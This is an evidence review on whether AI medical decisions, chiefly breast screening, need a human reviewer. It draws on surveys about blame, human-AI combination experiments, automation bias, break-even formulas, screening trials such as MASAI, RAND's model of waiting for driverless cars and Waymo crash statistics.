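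*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) examines a separate factor, control, in three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions. Participants chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers that differed in the quality of their results and in how much control they left to the user. The researchers found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Both results and control mattered, and their relative weight depended on the kind of decision.

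These were decisions about money and love, where people may expect more of a say than they do in the reading of an X-ray. But the distinction carries over. A radiologist who reads a mammogram takes control away from the patient just as the AI does. A woman who wants control would gain more from being able to refuse the AI, or to ask for a second reading, than from a doctor's signature on a result she had no part in. (Passengers who want a manual override in a driverless car have a similar wish.)

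### Blame before and after a harm

Rosendorf and colleagues also compared concern about responsibility with concern about errors. One group of respondents read that the two drones were equally risky. Another group read the same text with an added assurance that officers in the chain of command would have to answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. The assurance did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone, whereas a modest safety advantage had greatly increased it.

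In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. But these beliefs did not predict which drone people preferred, and respondents seldom mentioned responsibility when they explained their choices in their own words.

This result doesn't show that responsibility is unimportant to people. Respondents may have assumed from the start that some officer would answer for the strike, in which case they learned nothing new from the assurance. The two groups had only 391 members in total, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The respondents were also not the people the drone might hit.

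People may also care more about blame once somebody has been hurt. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that AI will lead to retribution gaps, cases in which an AI does harm and people want to punish someone, but nobody deserves to be punished. Kneer and Christen (2023) tested whether people react as he predicts in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a war crime, in which a general sends a combat aircraft to attack a factory and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for the others it was an AI system able to make its own decisions.

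Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but still rated it above the middle of the scale on average. In Japan, the AI's average rating did not differ significantly from the middle. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI, though still less responsible than the human pilot. The average for pilot and general together was about the same whether the pilot was human or an AI.

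People were therefore no less inclined to hold someone responsible when a machine replaced the human pilot. They shifted part of the responsibility to the general and left part with the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. Kneer and Christen see this as support for Danaher, but they asked who was responsible, not whether anyone should suffer for what happened. A war crime also provokes more anger than a missed tumour.

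The two weapons studies are compatible because Rosendorf's respondents chose a drone before anything had gone wrong, while Kneer and Christen's participants judged after soldiers had died. A hospital that surveys only healthy people about which system they would choose may therefore underestimate how many will want someone to blame after a missed cancer.

### What harmed people ask for

People already harmed by medical care are a better guide to that later demand. Only a tenth of those in the British survey described earlier wanted disciplinary action. But most harmed people never make a formal complaint, and those who do might be angrier. *Patient expectations of fair complaint handling in hospitals* summarises two surveys of people who had taken action. In one, Bark and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 491 people who had complained. About 90% wanted to spare others a similar experience,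 and 80% wanted staff to know what had happened and how it had affected the patient. Half wanted an apology, a quarter wanted an explanation and 9% wanted compensation.

The other survey, published by Vincent and colleagues in 1994, covered 227 patients and relatives who had gone to solicitors. Two thirds wanted money. About 90% agreed with each of three other reasons: they wanted to stop the same thing happening to anyone else, to get an explanation, and to make doctors realise what they had done. Many had received some explanation before they sued, but considered fewer than 15% of these explanations satisfactory.

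Wanting doctors "to realise what they had done" comes closest to blame. It may express a wish for recognition more than for punishment, but we can't tell which from people's agreement with a ready-made statement on a questionnaire. Both wishes are hard to satisfy when AI reads the images alone, because the AI that missed the tumour cannot realise anything. The people who chose the system and set its threshold could realise what they had done, but they never saw the patient's images.

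More recent evidence suggests some people sue because nobody will talk to them. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, drew on 728 patients for *Behavioural insights into patient motivation to make a claim for clinical negligence* (2018). The patients were generally dissatisfied with how staff had reacted to the incident and how the NHS had handled their complaints. NHS Resolution concluded that patients sometimes claim compensation to get answers the hospital could have given them at the time. In interviews for *Humanizing processes after harm part 1* (2025), a relative said that an immediate admission of the mistake would probably have prevented the claim.

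Some hospitals now try to provide those answers without waiting for a lawsuit. Communication-and-resolution programmes, which *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* (2025) describes as best practice in the United States and Canada, work roughly as follows, according to *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (2025):

1. The hospital tells the patient honestly what happened.
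2. If the care was inappropriate, the hospital apologises and offers fair compensation. If the care was reasonable, it still gives an honest and compassionate explanation.
3. The hospital quickly uses what it has learned to improve care for other patients.

None of these steps requires a culprit. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, note that most harm in healthcare arises from teams running into system failures rather than from one professional's actions. To follow these steps after its AI missed a tumour, a hospital would have to decide in advance what counts as inappropriate care by an AI, since even a well-run system will miss some cancers.

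The programmes have weaknesses that could be worse with an AI. A review of hospital responses, *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, found that patients often heard too little about what had changed to stop the error happening again. It also warned that an offer of money can affect how genuine an apology seems. In an Irish study, *Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process* (2026), an advocate said nearly everyone they dealt with wanted an acknowledgement and a sincere apology. A hospital director can sincerely apologise for choosing a faulty system. But these studies, like the British survey, covered care that humans gave, so we don't know whether patients would accept that in place of an apology from the person who misread their images.

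### Whether the preference survives deliberation and experience

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury gave 18 members of the public five days to hear and question expert witnesses and discuss four uses of AI, whereas most survey respondents spend a few minutes on a question they have never considered before. For each use, jurors voted for one of three systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one matched experts' accuracy and gave a partial explanation, and one outperformed experts but gave no explanation.

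| Use of AI | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a kidney patient mainly needs to know that she has a match, and that stroke patients don't usually hear how doctors reached a diagnosis anyway. But a rejected job applicant or an offender could use an explanation to do better next time, and an explanation would help people spot decisions based on biased data.

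Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Yet even if the other 13 all voted for the most accurate system, at least 18 of those 23 must have chosen it for strokes, and at least 20 for kidneys. The earlier question was general, though, so jurors may have answered it with criminal justice in mind as easily as medicine.

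Jurors did ask who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis proved fatal. They raised accountability only in the medical cases, where they also voted overwhelmingly for accuracy over explanation. But no option put a human in charge of the decision, so the votes don't show whether people would also give up a responsible doctor for accuracy. The choice of witnesses may have influenced jurors too. In the medical cases they heard from a kidney patient and a support worker from a stroke charity, while in the others they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions.

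The demand for a responsible human might weaken after years of good service from an AI and revive after one well-publicised failure. A review by Schaap and colleagues cites evidence that people turn against algorithms they think are error-prone and are more willing to rely on one when they have not seen it make mistakes. It also cites a finding that a stated preference for human advice does not predict whether people use it. Cities that are about to allow driverless taxis could be a good place to test how experience changes people's views. Researchers could poll the same residents before the taxis arrive and again a year or two later, and do the same in a similar city without them. They could also ask people whose views had changed whether they now expected fewer crashes or had stopped minding that there was no driver to blame.

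### Matching the response to the motive

A hospital can separate these motives by changing one thing at a time in its survey and seeing whether the demand for a doctor falls. The tests for blame and repair should begin with a harm that has already happened, such as a cancer the AI missed. Many people will have more than one motive, so satisfying one may reduce the demand without ending it.

| Motive | Test that reveals it | Response that would satisfy it |
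|---|---|---|
| Doubt that the AI is better | Give a random half of respondents credible error rates, including rates for people like them. Demand falls in that half. | Independent results from the hospital's own patients, with regular updates |
| Hope of a near-perfect answer | Keep the average error the same and vary how widely the errors spread. People choose the more variable method. | A plain account of what large errors do to patients, or a human opinion for those who still want one |
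| Wish for explanation | Offer a clear explanation of the AI's result, with no doctor making the decision. Demand falls. | A member of staff who can explain the result and answer questions |
| Wish for control | Let respondents refuse the AI or request a human reading. Demand for a doctor in every case falls. | The same right in practice, without a long wait |
| Wish for acknowledgement and repair | Describe a missed cancer, after which the hospital apologises, explains, pays and fixes the fault. Demand falls. | A communication-and-resolution programme that covers errors by AI |
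| Wish to blame or punish | Add that nobody was careless. People still want someone to suffer for the error. | Discipline for anyone who was at fault; if nobody was, the hospital has nothing fair to offer, and whether the wish deserves weight is an ethical question |
| Belief that a person ought to decide | Provide everything above. Demand remains. | A human who makes the decision |

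## Checking whether the AI does better with a human or alone

Many people who ask for a responsible human expect her to catch the AI's mistakes. If she does, and the hospital can spare her time, it should keep her involved, and accuracy doesn't conflict with accountability. The two conflict only if her involvement makes the results worse, or if it leaves them unchanged and takes time that other patients need.

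To check whether an AI does better with a human or alone, a hospital needs error rates for the human alone, the human with the AI, and the AI alone. Many studies leave out the AI alone. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone et al., 2026) describes a clinical study in which doctors' accuracy rose from 74.1% to 86.4% when they used AI. The AI helped the doctors, but those two figures don't show whether it would have scored above or below 86.4% without them.

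### A fair three-way comparison

All three arrangements should handle the same cases, and those cases should resemble the hospital's everyday ones. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI beat radiologists at reading mammograms in reader studies, which use prepared sets of images. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' past readings of consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally well. Radiologists may read prepared sets differently because these often contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does and nobody's treatment depends on the answers.

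Some studies also remove difficult cases. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, reviewed 28 studies and found that 24 explicitly excluded poor-quality images, although a hospital can't exclude the patients those images come from.

Researchers should report missed cases and false alarms separately, because adding a human can reduce one and increase the other. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an older comparison that did this for all three arrangements, using past mammograms.

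| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist without AI | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI clears normal-looking images and assists a radiologist with the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The combination of doctor and AI missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than either alone. But it achieved this without a human reading every image, so even this result doesn't support requiring a doctor's signature in every case.

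### How a human improves or worsens an AI's decisions

A human can improve an AI's results if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 20% of cancers, a radiologist misses 25%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both miss the same 5% of cancers (0.20 × 0.25), so a service that recalls a woman when either of them flags her will find 95%. But if each wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, the service will recall nearly 10% of them. In practice the gain is smaller, because some tumours are hard for both to see.

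The human may also know something the AI doesn't. In the Swedish screening programme, a woman may report a lump, and the radiologist can recall her if the mammogram isn't clearly normal. An AI that analyses only the image has no access to that report. (A hospital could also deal with this by sending every woman who reports a lump straight to a clinic, whoever reads her mammogram.)

A person with the final say can make an accurate AI's results worse by overruling it when it is right. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time, they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

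Other reviewers trust the machine too much. This tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

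| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown. An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. In a smaller study that Sánchez cites, ten NHS readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

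Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Sánchez also describes a trial of 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Ordinary double reading may therefore have the same problem when the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion.

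Fatigue and inattention also matter, and a better AI can make reviewers less attentive. Buijsman reports a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate AI spent less time and effort on the task and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate AI. Fear of blame can also change how closely a reviewer follows the AI.

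### The break-even point

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A human reviewer then checks every case. She corrects 40 of the 100 wrong outputs but also overrules 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 100 − 40 + 45 = 105 errors, slightly more than the AI made alone, even though she was eight times as likely to overrule a wrong output (40%) as a right one (5%).

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right outputs that she makes wrong.

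Error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

This is lower than *e* only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled outputs, so that ec > (1 − e)s. Rearranged, the condition is:

c / s > (1 − e) / e

| AI's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to overrule a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The reviewer in the example has a ratio of eight, so she would improve an AI that errs in more than about 11% of cases and worsen one that errs less often. A hospital that upgrades its AI therefore can't assume that a previously useful reviewer will still help. Her performance may change too, since a better AI's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

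The formula counts every error equally, which is wrong for breast screening. Suppose 10,000 women attend and 80 have cancer. The AI recalls 60 of those 80, along with 400 healthy women. A radiologist then reads every image and can overrule the AI in either direction.

| Women she reviews | Readings | Effect on cancers found | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 9,540 | 5 more | 48 more |
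| Recalled by the AI | 460 | 6 fewer | 200 fewer |

Total errors fall from 420 to 269, but the service misses 21 cancers instead of 20. The review is worthwhile only if avoiding 152 false alarms matters more than finding one extra cancer. The radiologist reads 1,908 images from the cleared group for each extra cancer she finds there, while her 460 readings of the recalled group halve the false alarms. These numbers are invented, but a hospital could fill in the same table by recording the AI's output before the radiologist sees it and tracking the women's outcomes.

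### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

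Humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. The result depended heavily on which that was. The combination beat the humans by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

In two of the tasks they describe, the AI was 73% accurate, so the break-even ratio was about 2.7 for both. People were only 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, while for every 100 birds they corrected 17 more than they spoiled.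 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human reviewer helps least on tasks where the AI most outperforms people, which is where the case for using the AI alone is strongest.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. The combination beat humans alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of human or AI alone by 0.35. Results varied widely between studies, and many of the tasks were not medical, so these averages can't show whether one hospital's radiologists improve on its AI's results.

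Direct evidence on doctors is scarcer. Sánchez searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors work out what is wrong from a full description of a patient. In that 2024 trial, fifty doctors worked through written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

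That gap is striking, but the scores measure the quality of written reasoning, not how often patients would have been misdiagnosed. The doctors and GPT-4 were also given the relevant facts, and gathering those is a large part of a doctor's work with a real patient. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. A more accurate model raises the break-even ratio for the doctor who reviews it, but doctors may also have become better at using such tools. A hospital would need to repeat the comparison with the model it plans to buy.

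### Fewer human readings in breast screening

The largest completed trial of AI in breast screening is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI, which ran at four Swedish sites. Swedish programmes normally use double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the trial changed this:

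1. A computer randomly assigned each woman's examination to standard double reading or to reading with AI.
2. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
3. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
4. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10 the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks.
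5. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's alarm was obviously false.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round.

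| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer human readings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which is more than the trial established. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and did so, which means that fewer human readings did not lead to a large rise in missed cancers.

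The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, some of the additional cancers might have surfaced only after the two years of follow-up, and some might never have caused harm, but detecting any of them raises the measured sensitivity. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

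MASAI tested a human advised by AI, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so every woman still had a blameable human for her result. The number of readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2. The trial supports removing most second readings, but it can't show what would happen if a hospital removed the remaining one. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

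We can roughly estimate the remaining radiologist's contribution from the AI's scores. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, the highest. A hospital that recalled only the women with that score would recall about a tenth of all women, compared with about 2% in the trial, and would still miss 10–13% of the cancers that radiologists had found. A higher threshold would reduce recalls but miss more cancers. Newer software misses fewer. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% between versions.

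A Spanish trial came closer to testing AI alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk examinations with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled more women (5.5% instead of 4.8%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*), and the trial could not rule out an increase larger than the researchers had decided to accept.

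Two radiologists also read every woman's images in the standard way, so no one's care depended on the AI alone. A hospital could safely use this design to test removing human readers. But the main outcomes did not include interval cancers, so they could not reveal tumours that both strategies missed. The extra cancers also came from examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, because the AI strategy could not count a cancer in a woman whom the AI had cleared.

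Some evidence supports using AI as the only initial reader. AuntMinnie reported that in ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, AI performed about as well as two radiologists, both alone and when paired with one radiologist. Radiologists also read the mammograms in that study.

England's new trial, launched in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It tests whether AI can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). Like MASAI, it keeps one human reader, but it could still inform a decision about AI alone if its researchers record and publish what the AI would have decided without the radiologist.

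### Where AI alone remains unproven

Good evidence already supports using AI alone for some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, with no specialist checking its results. Among 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets the US regulator had agreed in advance. Such results may not hold for another task or hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found that the accuracy of AI alone varied so much between studies that each screening programme needs to test it locally.

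An AI is hardest to test on unusual patients because there are few of them. A system can perform well on average across 100,000 women but badly for the 50 with a rare condition, because those 50 hardly affect the average. MASAI accepted women with breast implants and women with a history of breast cancer, which makes its sample more realistic than many. But it used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and it did not record participants' race or ethnicity. A hospital could keep a human reader for groups in which there is too little evidence of how the AI performs, provided the human does better than the AI in those groups.

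Changed equipment or software can make old evidence unreliable, as happened at the London sites, where the AI recalled far more women than expected. A human reviewer doesn't necessarily notice such failures. Sánchez describes an AI that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had worked with it throughout, but each saw one patient at a time and could not easily judge its overall error rate. Regularly checking the system's results across all patients would protect them better than having a doctor sign off on each alert.

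Other tasks have no agreed right answer. Sánchez cites an American system that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It predicted cost accurately, but it selected too few Black patients because hospitals spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error before a comparison of error rates can settle such a case.

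Breast screening has a milder version of this problem. In MASAI, the AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and the standard reading group had 45. About half of the additional cancers were high-grade, meaning their cells looked more abnormal. Doctors may disagree about which of the others were worth finding. Pairing a radiologist with the AI wouldn't resolve that disagreement, though she could discuss it with the patient.

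### Rules that rely on human review

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable and let the agencies and companies behind it shift responsibility to the person who reviews its decisions. For example, a government could defend a faulty algorithm for benefits claims by pointing out that an official approves each result, even if she has two minutes per case and almost always agrees with the algorithm.

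The experiments on automation bias support Green's first point. His second point applies to sign-off in particular, because sign-off supplies a human to blame whether or not she improves anything. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes a similar criticism of recent American policy. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors.

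Spatola wants agencies to improve the review by checking that reviewers have enough time, testing whether they still notice errors after long use of the system, and making sure they can overrule it in practice. Buijsman argues against reducing people to checking an AI's outputs and prefers arrangements in which a human can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. A radiologist meets this standard if she looks at an area the AI has marked and describes the tumour she sees there, but not if she approves a "clear" result because the score was low.

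There is evidence that the design matters. In MASAI, radiologists looked at each image before they saw the AI's marks, spent their second readings on the riskiest examinations, and found more cancers than two radiologists working without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task. They caution that this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Only three of the 106 experiments in their 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance.

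Green proposes that governments set conditions for using an algorithm rather than simply remove the human. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works before the public decides whether to allow it. A hospital could apply the same rule to its radiologists by adding past mammograms with known results, including some the AI had read wrongly, to their normal work. It could then check whether their review passes the break-even test by measuring how many of the AI's wrong readings they correct and how many of its right ones they make wrong, each as a share.

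## Counting the harm of requiring a human or waiting

If a human reviewer makes an AI's results worse, a hospital that keeps her accepts some avoidable harm. The amount depends on how many decisions the service makes, how much her review raises the error rate, and how often an error does serious harm. The hospital has to weigh this against the harm she would prevent in a rare, large failure of the AI.

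Extra serious harms per year = N × (a − b) × h − f × s

Here *N* is the number of decisions a year, *a* the error rate with the human, *b* the error rate of the AI alone, and *h* the share of errors that do serious harm. Large failures happen *f* times a year, and the human prevents *s* serious harms in each.

Suppose a health service makes one million decisions a year and one error in ten does serious harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

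| Arrangement | Error rate | Errors per year | Serious harms per year | Excess over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Human sign-off | 3.5% | 35,000 | 3,500 | 500 |
| AI alone | 3% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

Leaving aside large failures, requiring human sign-off leads to 500 more serious harms a year than using the AI alone, and keeping the AI out leads to 2,000 more. Sign-off therefore prevents three quarters of the harms that AI alone would prevent, so a regulator who can't accept AI alone still has a strong reason to allow the AI with sign-off.

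One kind of error usually does serious harm more often than another, so the service should calculate the harm from each kind separately. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 women, a radiologist's review avoided 152 false alarms but missed one more cancer. If half of missed cancers do serious harm and only one false alarm in 500 does, her review causes 0.5 serious harms and prevents about 0.3, even though it results in 151 fewer errors.

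### Large failures that a reviewer might stop

Now suppose a faulty software update raises the AI's error rate from 3% to 20% for a month. The service makes about 83,333 decisions a month, so the extra 17 percentage points produce about 14,167 more errors and 1,417 more serious harms. If human reviewers stop half of the additional errors and harms, they prevent about 708 serious harms.

Sign-off adds 500 serious harms in an ordinary year, so it does less harm overall than AI alone only if such a failure happens more often than about once every 17 months (708 ÷ 500 = 1.42 years). Keeping the AI out altogether is harder to justify, because it does less harm than AI alone only if failures happen more often than about once every eight and a half months.

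The break-even point doesn't depend on the number of decisions or the share that do serious harm, as long as errors in a failure are no more harmful than ordinary ones. A small clinic and a national service with the same error rates would have the same break-even point of 17 months. But it depends heavily on how long the fault lasts and how many of the errors reviewers catch.

| What changes | Serious harms prevented per failure | Sign-off pays if failures come more often than once in |
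|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 708 | 17 months |
| Reviewers stop a tenth of the extra errors instead of half | 142 | 3.4 months |
| Automatic monitoring ends the fault after a week, with or without reviewers | 163 | 3.9 months |
| Reviewers stop half the errors and raise an alarm that ends the fault after a week; without them it lasts a month | 1,253 | 30 months |

Reviewers are most valuable when nobody else is monitoring the overall results. Good monitoring replaces much of their work, and it may be cheaper than having a person approve a million decisions. A service also cannot assume that reviewers will report faults, since doctors worked with the faulty sepsis warning system for years without exposing it.

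The frequency of large failures is also the hardest number to find. To be 95% confident that they happen less than once every 17 months, a service would need about 51 months without one, assuming that they occur at random at a constant rate. Pooling records from many hospitals that use the same software wouldn't shorten this period much, because one bad update could affect them all at once. The ordinary difference between 3.5% and 3% is easier to measure. A trial with about 20,000 cases in each arrangement would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

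### RAND's model of waiting

Waiting for a better AI also causes harm. In the invented example, each year of waiting leads to 2,000 additional serious harms, even if the AI improves greatly in the meantime, because the service could have used the 3% version now and upgraded later.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, studied this choice for driverless cars in 2017, when the cars had done little real driving. They modelled road deaths under three policies, which allowed the cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that introducing the cars when they were only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

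The 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years compared with the stricter ones, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the short term, it led to fewer deaths in nearly all the conditions Kalra and Groves tried. In the long term, they found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths. The long-term results ranged from similar totals to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting.

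A backlash against early crashes could overturn this result. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, according to a speaker whom RAND quotes. If cars 10% safer than humans did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 352 deaths a year. Cars 90% safer would prevent about 3,168. So if the backlash delayed the much safer cars by one year, it would cancel nine years of benefit from the early ones. People who favour waiting need to show that early use would make later use worse or slower, not just that later cars will be better.

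### What driverless cars have done since

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has passed the stage RAND was worried about. By June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance.

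| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo's cars exceed RAND's 90% standard on serious injuries and its 75% standard on injuries of any kind. But the serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, so even if the estimate for human drivers is exact, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. Waymo needs a police report to count a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" until it has one, so a few late reports could lower the percentage noticeably.

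The human figures come from police records of crashes and state estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on similar kinds of road, excluding freeways, in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It counts every crash in which its moving cars make contact, whoever was at fault. For injuries of any kind, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of such crashes that drivers don't report to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage there.

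This comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It suits estimates of what happens when driverless taxis replace average traffic. A city deciding whether a taxi needs a driver would learn more from a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo says no public figures allow one. The company's estimates also don't adjust for the time of day, and some of its cars travel empty, so they have no occupants who could be injured. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

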